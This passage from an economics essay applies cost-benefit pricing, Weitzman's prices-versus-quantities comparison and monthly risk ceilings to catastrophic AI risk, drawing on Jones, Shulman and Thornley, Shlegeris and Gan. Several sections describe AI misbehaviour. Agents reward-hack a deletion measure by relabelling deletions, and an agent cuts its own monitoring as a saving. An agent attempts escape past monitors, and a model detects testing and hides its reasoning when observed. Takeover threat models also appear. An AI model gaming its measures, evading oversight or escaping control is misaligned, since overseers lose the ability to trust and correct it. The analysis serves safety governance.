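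For rarer dangers, companies could at least write down their estimates when they decide. Before the six-week delay, Anthropic could have asked its safety staff, its security staff and an outside evaluator to estimate separately how much each week would reduce the risk. If their answers differed a thousandfold, as they might, its leaders would know that the estimates could not justify choosing six weeks over four. Plaintiffs could later use the estimates in court, as they used carmakers' analyses.

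### A price for machines to follow

AI agents as well as people would now use a posted price. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models write most of the code at major AI companies. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic estimates that Claude models lead 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans* reports that people at OpenAI still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. But many smaller choices, such as whether a program makes a backup before it deletes a file, now arise while an AI agent is writing code.

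An agent could do the arithmetic more thoroughly than a busy engineer. It could compare ten versions of a confirmation prompt at the posted price of $50,000 per deletion, list the added cost of each safer version, and redo the comparison whenever the software changed. If leadership raised the price to $80,000, every agent could apply the new figure within minutes. Hayek's "man on the spot" would then often be an agent with detailed information about the code but perhaps little about how much the data matters to the customer.

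Mistakes in a price would spread just as quickly. An engineer who saw a price of $500 per deletion would probably ask whether the figure was missing two zeros. An agent might ask too, but if it didn't, thousands of copies could remove backups overnight. Leadership could limit the damage by requiring a person to approve any change that removes an existing safeguard, even if the change passes at the posted price.

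Agents can also satisfy a measure without doing what its designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. If a company scores its agents on revenue minus $50,000 per recorded deletion, an agent can improve its score by preventing deletions or by recording them as customer requests. Human teams face the same temptation, as when managers inflate transfer prices. But an agent can test far more ways of improving a score than people can, and training may reinforce whichever one works. The company therefore needs to count deletions in a system the agents cannot change.

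Agents should not apply the price to their own supervision. If monitoring added 20% to the cost of a job, an agent trying to finish the job cheaply would see cutting it as an obvious saving, especially if no harm had occurred recently. An agent that underestimated its own chance of misbehaving would conclude that monitoring wasn't worth the money, even though such an agent needs monitoring most.

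## A dollar value for catastrophic AI risk

Outsiders can't work out from past delays what OpenAI or Anthropic would pay to make a catastrophe less likely. Economists instead calculate what it would be worth to reduce the chance of a disaster that could kill everyone.

### From one life to a share of national income

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts with the value of a statistical life that US agencies use, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. But the payment would protect all the years a person has left. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the payment over that time, at 5% to 10% of their income a year.

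Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount. A 2020 model by Jones and two colleagues estimated that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, but money may remove only part of it. In Jones's model, a typical person divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. The risk of extinction, δ(*x*), falls as *x* rises, and it strikes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person chooses *x* to maximise

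u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*, subject to *c* + *x* = *y*.

Here u(*c*) is the satisfaction from consumption during the period, *V* is the satisfaction from all the years afterwards if humanity survives, and β reduces *V* because it comes later. The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much satisfaction now as it adds in expected later life:

u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*)β*V*.

If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this becomes

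*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*.

The first term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second is the risk, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth. Jones starts with low values, an η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, which would justify spending about 1.8% of GDP.

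For the full calculation, Jones also assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable portion. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $13,400 per American per year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

| Assumption | Baseline | Best spending with a lower value | Best spending with a higher value |
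|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | 8.3% of GDP (at 0.5%) | 23.2% (at 2%) |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 5.9% (at 20%) | 20.8% (at 80%) |
| Share of that part removed by one year's GDP | 50% | 7.2% (at 20%) | 12.5% (at 80%) |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | 8.3% (at $5 million) | 20.2% (at $15 million) |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 16.9% (at 5) | 10.2% (at 20) |

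Very effective safeguards lower the best level of spending, because a country can remove most of the avoidable risk with less money. The baseline gives no weight to people not yet born. If Jones counts as many future people as are alive today, the best level of spending rises to 29.5%.

### How firm is the 15.8%?

Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew these inputs at random, with the starting risk between zero and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and almost always zero in the rest. With starting risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and only 13% of the simulations gave zero.

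The best amount to spend is zero when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. With everything else at the baseline, Jones's formula gives zero spending if the starting risk is below about 0.24%. That cutoff is probably too high, because the model contains no cheap safeguards. Spending 1% of one year's American GDP, or nearly $300 billion, removes only about 0.7% of the removable risk in the model. Some real safeguards should reduce risk much more per dollar, as Anthropic's filters did once they needed only 1% more computing power.

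Only one input in the table, the value of a statistical life, is based on data, and Jones has to apply it to a risk about a hundred times larger than those in the wage studies. The model partly allows for this because each dollar people give up hurts more as they get poorer. Without that allowance, the same formula would give about 21% of GDP instead of 15.8%. The two assumptions about what money can do are guesses. The calculation is good evidence that a 1% risk of extinction would justify a very large effort if money could reduce it, but weak evidence for any particular share of GDP.

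### Catastrophe in an ordinary government budget

Governments could reach a similar conclusion with the method they already use for road safety. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assess a package of measures for the United States that includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, steps to prevent nuclear war, and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a disaster that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

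Such a disaster would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population. If Americans faced the same odds as everyone else, the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and discount the total by 7% a year for ten years, which makes the package worth $646 billion. With the values they consider more reasonable, it is worth more than 20 times its cost.

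Shulman and Thornley calculate that about 80% of the $646 billion, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. This matters to their argument because some philosophers defend such spending mainly for the sake of the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They think a government that consistently followed this reasoning would demand sacrifices voters would reject. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires much smaller sacrifices but still justifies far more than the United States spends now.

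Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI, out of about $320 billion in itemised costs for the whole package. On their cautious assumptions, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody can check whether a research programme would achieve it. For pandemics, they can point to Covid-19 and argue that the measures would be worth buying to prevent another disease of that size. AI has no comparable precedent, so the case for spending on it depends on their judgement that the package as a whole has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

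### $8 trillion per basis point

An AI developer could use the same arithmetic to post a price. A convenient unit is one basis point (0.01 percentage points) of human extinction risk. CNA's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* puts the world's population at more than 8.2 billion, so one basis point is roughly 800,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per death, the price is about $8 trillion per basis point.

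Using the American value for everyone is a moral choice. People in poor countries spend less on safety because they have less money, so a company that valued their lives by that spending would count their deaths as smaller losses. Counting only the 330 million Americans in Shulman and Thornley's calculation would lower the price to $330 billion.

The price also applies only to small changes in risk. At $8 trillion per basis point, a 1% chance of extinction would be an $800 trillion loss, several times the world's annual income. Nobody could pay that, which is why Jones's answer is a share of income rather than the risk multiplied by the value of everyone's life.

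A company that counted only its own losses would put a far lower dollar value on extinction risk. According to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.63 trillion on December 3, 2026. Extinction would wipe out all of it, so one basis point of risk costs shareholders $163 million in expectation. The public loss is about 50,000 times as large. Counting employees' lives would add only $10 million for a company with 10,000 employees, because one basis point is one expected death among them.

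Market value is a strange basis for a safety price in any case. Eight days earlier, Anthropic's shares had touched a low of $73.85, which made the company worth about $1 trillion and one basis point of that value worth about $100 million. By December 3 the shares were at $122.18. A safety price tied to the shares would have risen by 65% in that time, without a matching increase in the danger from Anthropic's models.

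### Why the company's loss is so small

Part of the gap comes from limited liability. Shareholders can lose everything they invested in a company, but they generally don't have to pay its remaining debts. Suppose a safeguard removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. The safeguard is worth $1 billion to the public but at most $163 million to Anthropic's shareholders, because they can lose no more than the value of their shares. If the disaster would do only $100 billion of damage, courts could in principle make the company pay for all of it, and this part of the gap would close. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to bring a claim.

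Victims of a survivable disaster might collect much less than $1.63 trillion. Most of a fast-growing company's market value reflects expected future profits, and a company that had just caused a catastrophe would probably not earn them.

Insurance could narrow the gap, because an insurer that expected to pay for a disaster would charge riskier companies more. The premium would then act as a price set by someone outside the company. But CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that the insurance industry as a whole may not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

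Some losses also fall on rivals. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the same prospectus warning that a serious incident with any company's advanced AI could lead to public backlash and regulation that hurt Anthropic. An incident at Anthropic could likewise hurt other AI companies, so a developer that counts only its own losses leaves out the damage its accidents would do to the rest of the industry.

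A developer may spend too little on safety even when no accident could bankrupt it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The agencies lose money when the model gives bad advice, so they will pay more for a safer one. But the supplier doesn't receive the full value of the improvement, so it may invest too little. Tsoy's analysis covers small errors but not catastrophes, for which the supplier's share of the loss would be even smaller.

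Jones calls the effects that AI companies' decisions have on other people "huge externalities" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. A tax would make companies pay for some of the harm to others, but setting its rate would require the same missing risk estimates.

Anthropic's leaders could choose to count public losses themselves. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it has pledged to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. A separate trust can elect or remove most of the board, and seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes. The leaders therefore have considerable freedom to post a price above $163 million, but the company's legal status doesn't specify what that price should be.

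At a price of $8 trillion, it would be worth giving up Anthropic's entire market value to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 50,000. Taken literally, this price implies that Anthropic should close if closing reduced the risk by more than that. Closing might not do so, because rivals would carry on. The comparison also counts everyone's losses from AI but only the shareholders' gains. It leaves out the benefits customers usually get beyond what they pay for, and the diseases AI may help to cure. In earlier work, Jones found that people might reasonably accept quite large risks from AI if it also lowered ordinary death rates. A company that publishes a price for harm should also count public benefits, though these are easy to exaggerate.

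### One price, opposite answers

A company would struggle to use the $8 trillion figure even if its leaders agreed on it. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion, and three employees estimate how much it lowers the chance of extinction.

| Estimated fall in the chance of extinction | Worth at $8 trillion per basis point | Worth at $163 million per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $80 trillion | $1.63 billion |
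| 1 in 1 million | $80 billion | $1.63 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | $80 million | $1,630 |

At the public price, the safeguard is clearly worth the money if the second person is right and a waste of money if the third is. The first and second people disagree in the same way at the company's price. The two estimates in each pair differ by a factor of a thousand, and no test could settle which is correct, whereas the coding team could check its estimates by counting deletions afterwards.

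Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem. The average of 1 in a million and 1 in a billion is about 1 in 2 million, so the higher estimate largely determines the result, and one colleague's optimistic estimate could be enough to get a safety team's project funded. At $8 trillion, a $1 billion project passes if it lowers the risk by 1 in 80 million, and a determined advocate could claim that for almost anything. The public price is so high that it can't help a company choose among safety projects unless the estimates are good enough to rank them.

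Anthropic has told investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. The company also warned that its models may notice when it is testing them, which limits how well it can assess their safety. A safeguard might therefore look effective in tests and fail in use. Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work in a sample week in July. A price of $8 trillion or $163 million can't show whether 6% is too little without an estimate of what the next 1% would achieve.

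### How far the risk estimates diverge

Researchers also disagree about how large the total risk is. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over a century, and the researcher Joseph Carlsmith, who put it above 10% by 2070. An existential catastrophe is extinction or anything else that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control untrustworthy AI models, expects AI companies to impose a 10% or 20% risk of an AI takeover every year.

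| Estimate | Event | Period | Rough equivalent over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, 1% | Extinction | About 10 years | 1% |
| Ord, 10% | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1% |
| Carlsmith, over 10% | Existential catastrophe | 2021 to 2070 | Over 2% |
| Hubinger, over 10% | AI kills humanity | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Shlegeris, 10% to 20% a year | AI takeover | 1 year | 65% to 89% |

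The last column spreads each risk evenly over time, which is crude. Ord may well expect most of the danger in particular decades, and Shlegeris doesn't predict that companies will keep imposing the same risk for ten years. The estimates also cover different events, since an AI could take control without killing everyone. Even so, they probably reflect real disagreement. Four of these five come from people who study such risks or work to reduce them, and sceptics would presumably give lower figures.

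Jones cites a survey of a wider group, more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Their median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, and the mean was above 10%. Shulman and Thornley note that answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly when the wording changed slightly, so a median of 5% may not reflect a stable belief.

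Disagreement about the total risk matters more to a company that counts only its own losses than to one that uses the public price. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and removes one-hundredth of the risk over the next ten years. If the total risk is 1%, the safeguard removes one basis point, and if the total is 65%, it removes 65. At the company's own price of $163 million per basis point, the safeguard is worth $163 million in the first case and about $10.6 billion in the second, so whether it is worth buying depends on which estimate the company believes. At the public price of $8 trillion per basis point, it is worth far more than it costs in both cases. A company that used the public price would have more use for evidence about what fraction of the risk the safeguard removes, which is even harder to find than evidence about the total.

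### Trading safety for usefulness

Shlegeris's own model, set out in 2026, does not require a dollar value. In it, a developer gives up some of an AI system's usefulness to make it safer. People who want more safety can invent safeguards that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness, or persuade the developer to give up more usefulness, which Shlegeris calls increasing its safety budget.

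The model fits two kinds of developer. A "rushed reasonable developer" has the same values and beliefs as the people worried about catastrophe, but can't simply stop. It may have a competitor a year behind and think it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up. The other kind cares much less about these risks, and the people who care more have limited influence over it.

Safety and usefulness mean different things in different versions of the trade-off. For a reasonable developer, safety can be the chance that its own AI does not cause a catastrophe by acting against its wishes, and usefulness the chance that nobody else causes one. Usefulness can also be the developer's speed, so a safeguard might reduce usefulness as much as slowing all the developer's work by 20% would. In research on controlling AI, Shlegeris defines safety as how well things turn out if the model is secretly working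 against its developer, and usefulness as how well they turn out if it isn't. When a developer cares less about the risk, usefulness is what the developer wants and safety is what the people worried about the risk want.

When a safeguard lowers one risk of catastrophe but raises another, a basis point of either risk should count the same. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance that the developer's own AI causes a catastrophe by 3 basis points, but also delays the developer, which lets a careless rival catch up and raises the chance of a catastrophe elsewhere by 2 basis points. The developer should adopt the safeguard, because the total risk falls by 1 basis point. If the delay raised the other risk by 5 basis points, the developer should not adopt it.

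A reader of Shlegeris's post objected that a perfectly reasonable developer would already be making exactly these trades. Better safeguards would still help, but pressing the developer to spend more on safety would lead it to accept trades that raised the total risk. The reader added that pressure still makes sense in practice, because real AI companies are not perfectly reasonable and run too much risk with their own systems. If a company later became too reluctant to hand work over to trustworthy AI systems, however, pushing it towards usefulness might lower the total risk.

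The objection is correct on that definition, and it also shows how easily a company could abuse the one-for-one rule. A developer that wants to go ahead can always say that its rivals are more dangerous, and nobody can measure the risk from a rival any better than the risk from the developer's own models.

Shlegeris also argues that if extra progress is worth less to a reasonable developer the faster it is already moving, anything that makes the developer more capable will also lead it to spend more on safety. Research that makes AI more powerful could therefore increase the safety budget. Shlegeris thinks the effect is weaker than it sounds, because advances spread to competitors through products, new hires and conversations.

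### When outside pressure distorts the choice

A developer that cares less about catastrophic risk can still make efficient trades if the right people choose the safeguards. Suppose employees who would be hard to replace threaten to quit, and the company agrees to safety measures that cost it up to $500 million. If the employees pick the measures, they will choose the ones that reduce risk the most per dollar. Because they work there, they can also check whether the company keeps its promise. The shadow price of the company's limit is the cost per unit of risk removed by the last measure they can afford.

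Shlegeris's model fails when a company is trying to satisfy someone whose beliefs differ from its own. Suppose safeguard A costs $20 million and removes 2 units of risk, but works deep inside the company's systems, where no inspector will see it. Safeguard B costs $30 million and removes 1 unit, but can be demonstrated convincingly. A is the better choice at any positive price on risk, because it is cheaper and removes more risk. But a company that mainly wants to reassure a regulator will buy B.

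Employees can cause the same distortion if they complain about whatever annoys them. Outside assessors can cause it too, because they have to make arguments that their audience finds reasonable, and the company will then concentrate on those arguments. Laws have the further problem that legislators must choose safeguards in advance and favour ones that outsiders can verify, while companies lobby to change the details. In these cases, Shlegeris recommends judging each proposal partly by how hard it would be to get the company to adopt it. That depends partly on the safeguard's cost and on whether an outsider can understand it and check that it is in place.

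A law that limited each company's yearly risk of an AI takeover would avoid this problem in principle, because the company could meet the limit in whatever way cost it least. Shlegeris doubts that governments will pass one, because a government that believed companies were imposing a yearly risk of 10% or 20% would do something much more drastic than argue over which figure to allow. If a company reported that its risk was below a legal limit, Shlegeris would almost certainly distrust the company's estimate before concluding that the limit was too high.

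## Monthly ceilings on catastrophic risk: limiting the quantity instead

A risk ceiling limits how much danger a company may create, but the cost of staying within the limit can vary. A posted price sets what the company will pay to remove each unit of danger, so the amount that remains depends on what safeguards cost. The choice between them matters when leaders have to commit before they know those costs. If they know the costs exactly, they can get the same result either way, as with the limit of 65 deletions and the price of $50,000.

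### Weitzman's comparison

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out which approach does better in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Suppose leadership has to set either a required amount of safety or a price for it, and aims for the point where the expected cost of one more unit equals the benefit. The teams then discover the true cost. They supply a required amount whatever it costs, but if they face a price instead, they supply less when safety turns out to be expensive and more when it is cheap. Some adjustment is right, but teams may adjust too far, because the price stays the same while each missing unit of safety does more harm than the last.

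If marginal cost and marginal benefit are straight lines, the expected advantage of the price over the quantity is

Δ = σ²(*c* − *b*) / 2*c*².

Here *c* is how much the marginal cost rises with each additional unit of safety, *b* is how much the marginal benefit falls, and σ² is the variance of leadership's error about the marginal cost. Setting a price works better than limiting the quantity if *c* is larger than *b*, and worse if *c* is smaller.

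Return to the company that wants to prevent 35 deletions a year at a marginal cost of $50,000, but suppose that each further deletion now costs $2,000 more to prevent than the one before. The true marginal cost is equally likely to be $20,000 higher or $20,000 lower than expected. If the deletions affect separate customers, each does about the same harm, and the marginal benefit might fall by only $500 per deletion prevented. Then

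Δ = 20,000² × (2,000 − 500) / (2 × 2,000²) = $75,000 a year in favour of the price.

Now suppose a small repair team restores lost data and falls further behind with every extra case, so that the marginal benefit changes by $8,000 per deletion. Then

Δ = 20,000² × (2,000 − 8,000) / (2 × 2,000²) = −$300,000, so the fixed quantity is better.

The table gives the number of deletions prevented if the cost turns out to be $20,000 higher than expected.

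| Change in marginal benefit per deletion | With a fixed quantity | With a price | Best number |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 35 | 25 | 27 |
| $8,000 | 35 | 25 | 33 |

Errors about the benefit of safety don't appear in the formula because they do equal damage under both approaches, as long as they are unrelated to errors about the cost.

### Which case fits catastrophic AI risk?

Weitzman's formula seems to favor a price for catastrophic risk when the risk is measured in units of probability, although people often assume that a catastrophe calls for a fixed limit. Lowering the chance of extinction from 2% to 1.99% saves as many expected lives as lowering it from 1% to 0.99%, so the marginal benefit is nearly flat. The marginal cost probably rises steeply, because a company that has already bought cheap filters and monitoring has to start delaying whole models to reduce the risk further.

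However, errors in estimating the cost of safety are probably related to errors in estimating its benefit. A model that is unexpectedly hard to make safe is likely to be unexpectedly dangerous too. Because safety would cost more for such a model, teams that follow a price would buy less of it when they need more, which favours a fixed quantity.

Whether a limit works better than a price also depends on which quantity leadership limits. The danger may rise sharply with a model's capability, even though each basis point of probability adds the same expected harm. In that case, a limit on capability could work better than a price on it. Weitzman's comparison also assumes that someone can observe the quantity, which is the hardest condition to meet when the quantity is the probability of a catastrophe.

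### A ceiling of 1% a month

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could require each leading AI company to keep the existential risk it creates each month below a ceiling, such as 1%. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from a company's plans for an upcoming period. A weighted average of their estimates would determine whether the company complied.

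The 1% comes from an illustration of the takeoff period, the time between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The ceiling might lower that chance to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Split among three companies, that risk is roughly 1% each per month.

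A monthly ceiling limits total risk only if something also limits the number of months. If three companies each ran a 1% risk, the ceiling in this example, every month for 18 months, the chance that at least one of them would cause a catastrophe would be about 42%. If safety work extended the period to 30 months and they stayed at the ceiling throughout, the chance would be about 60%.

A company could comply with the ceiling in whatever way was cheapest. It might switch to an AI design that is safer but ten times less efficient, or withdraw a model caught trying to pass its own goals on to its successor. It could also speed up when it had good evidence that the next step was safe.

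The AI Futures Project considers a well-run ceiling the best of its four options but also the hardest to prepare, so it suggests starting with simpler rules. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Another requires companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The last bars companies from using any model less than about nine months old for AI research, a much longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait.

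Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, later proposed directly limiting capability research. They estimate that a cap of 15% of a company's computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use that time to agree on more lasting rules.

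Companies would first have to log how they use their chips, publish the totals and let an auditor check them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every way of slowing AI needs such checks, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. A risk ceiling needs them too, because an assessor can't include the risk of a training run they don't know about.

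### Why a ceiling and a deadline can conflict

Governments may not accept unlimited delay if a rival could overtake them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, models a regulator that promises both a ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay. An AI lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At any moment, the danger per month is

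(*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the danger of operating the current model for a month, and *k* is the danger of each step towards a stronger one. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves the danger, so knowledge gained early makes every later model less dangerous.

Gan takes the 18-month takeoff period and the 75% risk from the AI Futures Project's illustration and allows 12 months of delay. The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 0.0492 in total. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a danger of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. The lab therefore needs

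*S* ≥ ln 57 ≈ 4.05.

With every chip working on safety, *S* grows by at most 0.236 a month, so the lab needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months it has. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the lab needs at least 34 months, and no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. The same is true whenever productivity is below 57% of the assumed level.

Gan also finds a policy that keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. For the first year, the lab uses all its computing power for safety research. It then develops models at the original pace, but this takes only an eighth of its computing power instead of half, because its supply of chips has quadrupled. The rest goes to safety. At the lowest productivity that works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers would receive no service for 30 months, so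 the policy is more useful as proof that both promises can be kept than as a business plan.

The 12-month deadline is uncertain too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work closely. A year's delay is therefore plausible only if a slower American industry also gives Chinese companies less to copy.

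Fixed shares of computing power avoid missed deadlines but leave the risk uncertain. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, keeping to the ceiling delays the lab by 25 months instead of 12. With fixed shares the delay is still 12 months, but the lab reaches each stage with less protection. If safety research achieves nothing, the fixed shares in Gan's scenario make a catastrophe 5.4 percentage points more likely than going at full speed does, because the lab spends longer operating dangerous models without learning how to control them.

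### Taking computing power from customers

In a companion paper, Gan compares two ways a lab can get more computing power for safety research. It can serve customers less or do less capability research. The lab starts with 45% of its computing power serving customers, 50% in capability research and 5% in safety research. The regulator allows customers to lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months of service.

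Taking the computing power from customers, and using more of it early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25% instead, it falls to 14%. Among the other rules Gan tested, the best one that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

In both cases the policy removes about 48% of the cumulative danger over the whole period. The proportions match because the model assumes that safety knowledge reduces every danger by the same fraction, whatever its initial size. The main calibration also relies on the AI Futures Project's judgement that better regulation could lower a 75% risk to 40%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats that as the effect of a year's pause, which implies that a month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later danger. Nobody has measured this effect,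 so the fall from 75% to 51% follows from an opinion about how well safety research works and isn't evidence for that opinion.

The results also depend on old safety knowledge protecting new models. If half of that knowledge stops working as models become more capable, the policy of learning first needs safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. Gan also assumes that the lab obeys the rules and that the danger ends when AI surpasses top experts. If such an AI could still escape control a year later, the total risk would be higher.

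Even the choice to take computing power from customers depends on how much of it would serve them after the takeoff period. If that share is below 63.5%, capability research is the better source. Gan notes that, according to one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. If research kept a share that high, the lab would fall well below the threshold. The papers make a stronger case for doing safety research early than for taking the computing power from customers.

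### Dividing a ceiling among teams

A company with a ceiling of 1% a month still has to decide how much of that risk each team may create. Suppose assessors estimate its current risk at 1.3%, or 130 basis points, so it has to remove 30 basis points. Three teams can each remove up to 20.

| Team | Monthly cost per basis point removed |
|---|---|
| Research agents | $1 million |
| Customer products | $4 million |
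| New training run | $10 million |

If leadership tells each team to remove 10 basis points, the total cost is $150 million a month. The cheapest plan is for the research agents team to remove 20 and the products team 10, which costs $60 million. Leadership can get this result by posting a price of about $4 million per basis point, the shadow price of the ceiling. It could instead give each team an allowance and let them trade, as Cassini's instrument teams traded mass and power. The training team would pay other teams to make its cuts, at a price that should settle near $4 million per basis point.

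This price doesn't require anyone to put a value on human extinction, but it also can't show whether the ceiling is strict enough. If the company used the price derived from the value of a statistical life, $8 trillion per basis point, it should remove all 60 basis points available and look for more.

If exceeding the ceiling by even a little would close the company, the marginal benefit of safety is steep around the ceiling, and Weitzman's comparison favours allowances. With a posted price, if costs rose unexpectedly, the teams would remove less risk and push the company over its limit. Tradable allowances keep the total risk fixed and still let the team with the lowest costs make most of the reductions.

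Dividing risk is harder than dividing kilograms because one team's risk depends on what the others do. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given month that an agent tries to escape, and a 5% chance that monitoring would miss the attempt. The chance of an undetected attempt is then 10 basis points. Halving either chance removes 5 basis points, but halving both removes only 7.5, so leadership can't add up the reductions that the agent team and the monitoring team each say they can make.

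When safety research protects every later model, the team that funds it gets only part of the benefit, so it will do too little if it considers only its own allowance. Leadership would have to fund that work centrally. Leadership also couldn't run these allowances like Google's error budgets, because nobody can count how much risk of extinction a team used last month. Teams would be trading forecasts, and a team that underestimated its own risk would seem to have spare allowance to sell.

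### Can anyone measure a 1% risk?

The most serious objection to a ceiling is that assessors can't tell whether a company is under it. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that about half the time, OpenAI's Astra model could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model even though the testers had warned that they could not judge its safety. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) adds that rapid progress and the cost of computing power are making it harder for researchers to do such tests.

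How a regulator combines assessors' estimates could matter as much as the evidence. Suppose three assessors estimate a company's monthly risk at 0.01%, 0.5% and 5%. Their average is 1.8%, so the company fails, but it would pass if the regulator used the median, 0.5%. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that existing outside assessments have gaps and that METR's gives no numerical estimate of risk. The project also expects companies to press assessors for lower figures, and warns that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked.

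A ceiling can still improve decisions when the risk estimates are wrong, provided they are wrong in the same way for everyone. If assessors overstate all risks fivefold, the ceiling is stricter than intended, but companies still have a reason to choose the safer of two designs. However, they would have little reason to buy safeguards that assessors can't see or understand.

Shlegeris objects that a government that believed these numbers would never permit that much risk. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the catastrophe could kill everyone. The AI Futures Project makes the same comparison and calls its own threshold "enormously high". It replies that even 1% may be extremely difficult to achieve and that the target should reflect what the United States can do without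 losing its lead to China, but these reasons don't make the threshold easier for a politician to approve.

Governments could avoid approving a probability of killing people by writing laws that set thresholds for specific activities instead. IFP, an American think tank, proposes identifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks. A company that crossed the threshold for one of these kinds of research would have an incentive to move resources to customers or to safety work. Someone would still have to decide how much danger is acceptable.

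### Relabelling capability work as safety work

A fixed share of computing power for safety is easier to check than the probability of a catastrophe, but it gives companies a reason to relabel their work. A lab that must use 25% of its computing power for safety could train a model to program better and call the project research into reliable code. The label would not necessarily be dishonest, because much research improves both safety and capability.

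To discourage companies from counting capability research as safety research, the AI Futures Project would make them publish the code and results of the work they count as safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that mislabeled capability research would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies would also avoid using their most valuable code in those experiments, which could make the safety research less relevant to their real systems. The project suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, so that little is lost if companies misuse it, and raising it once the rules work.

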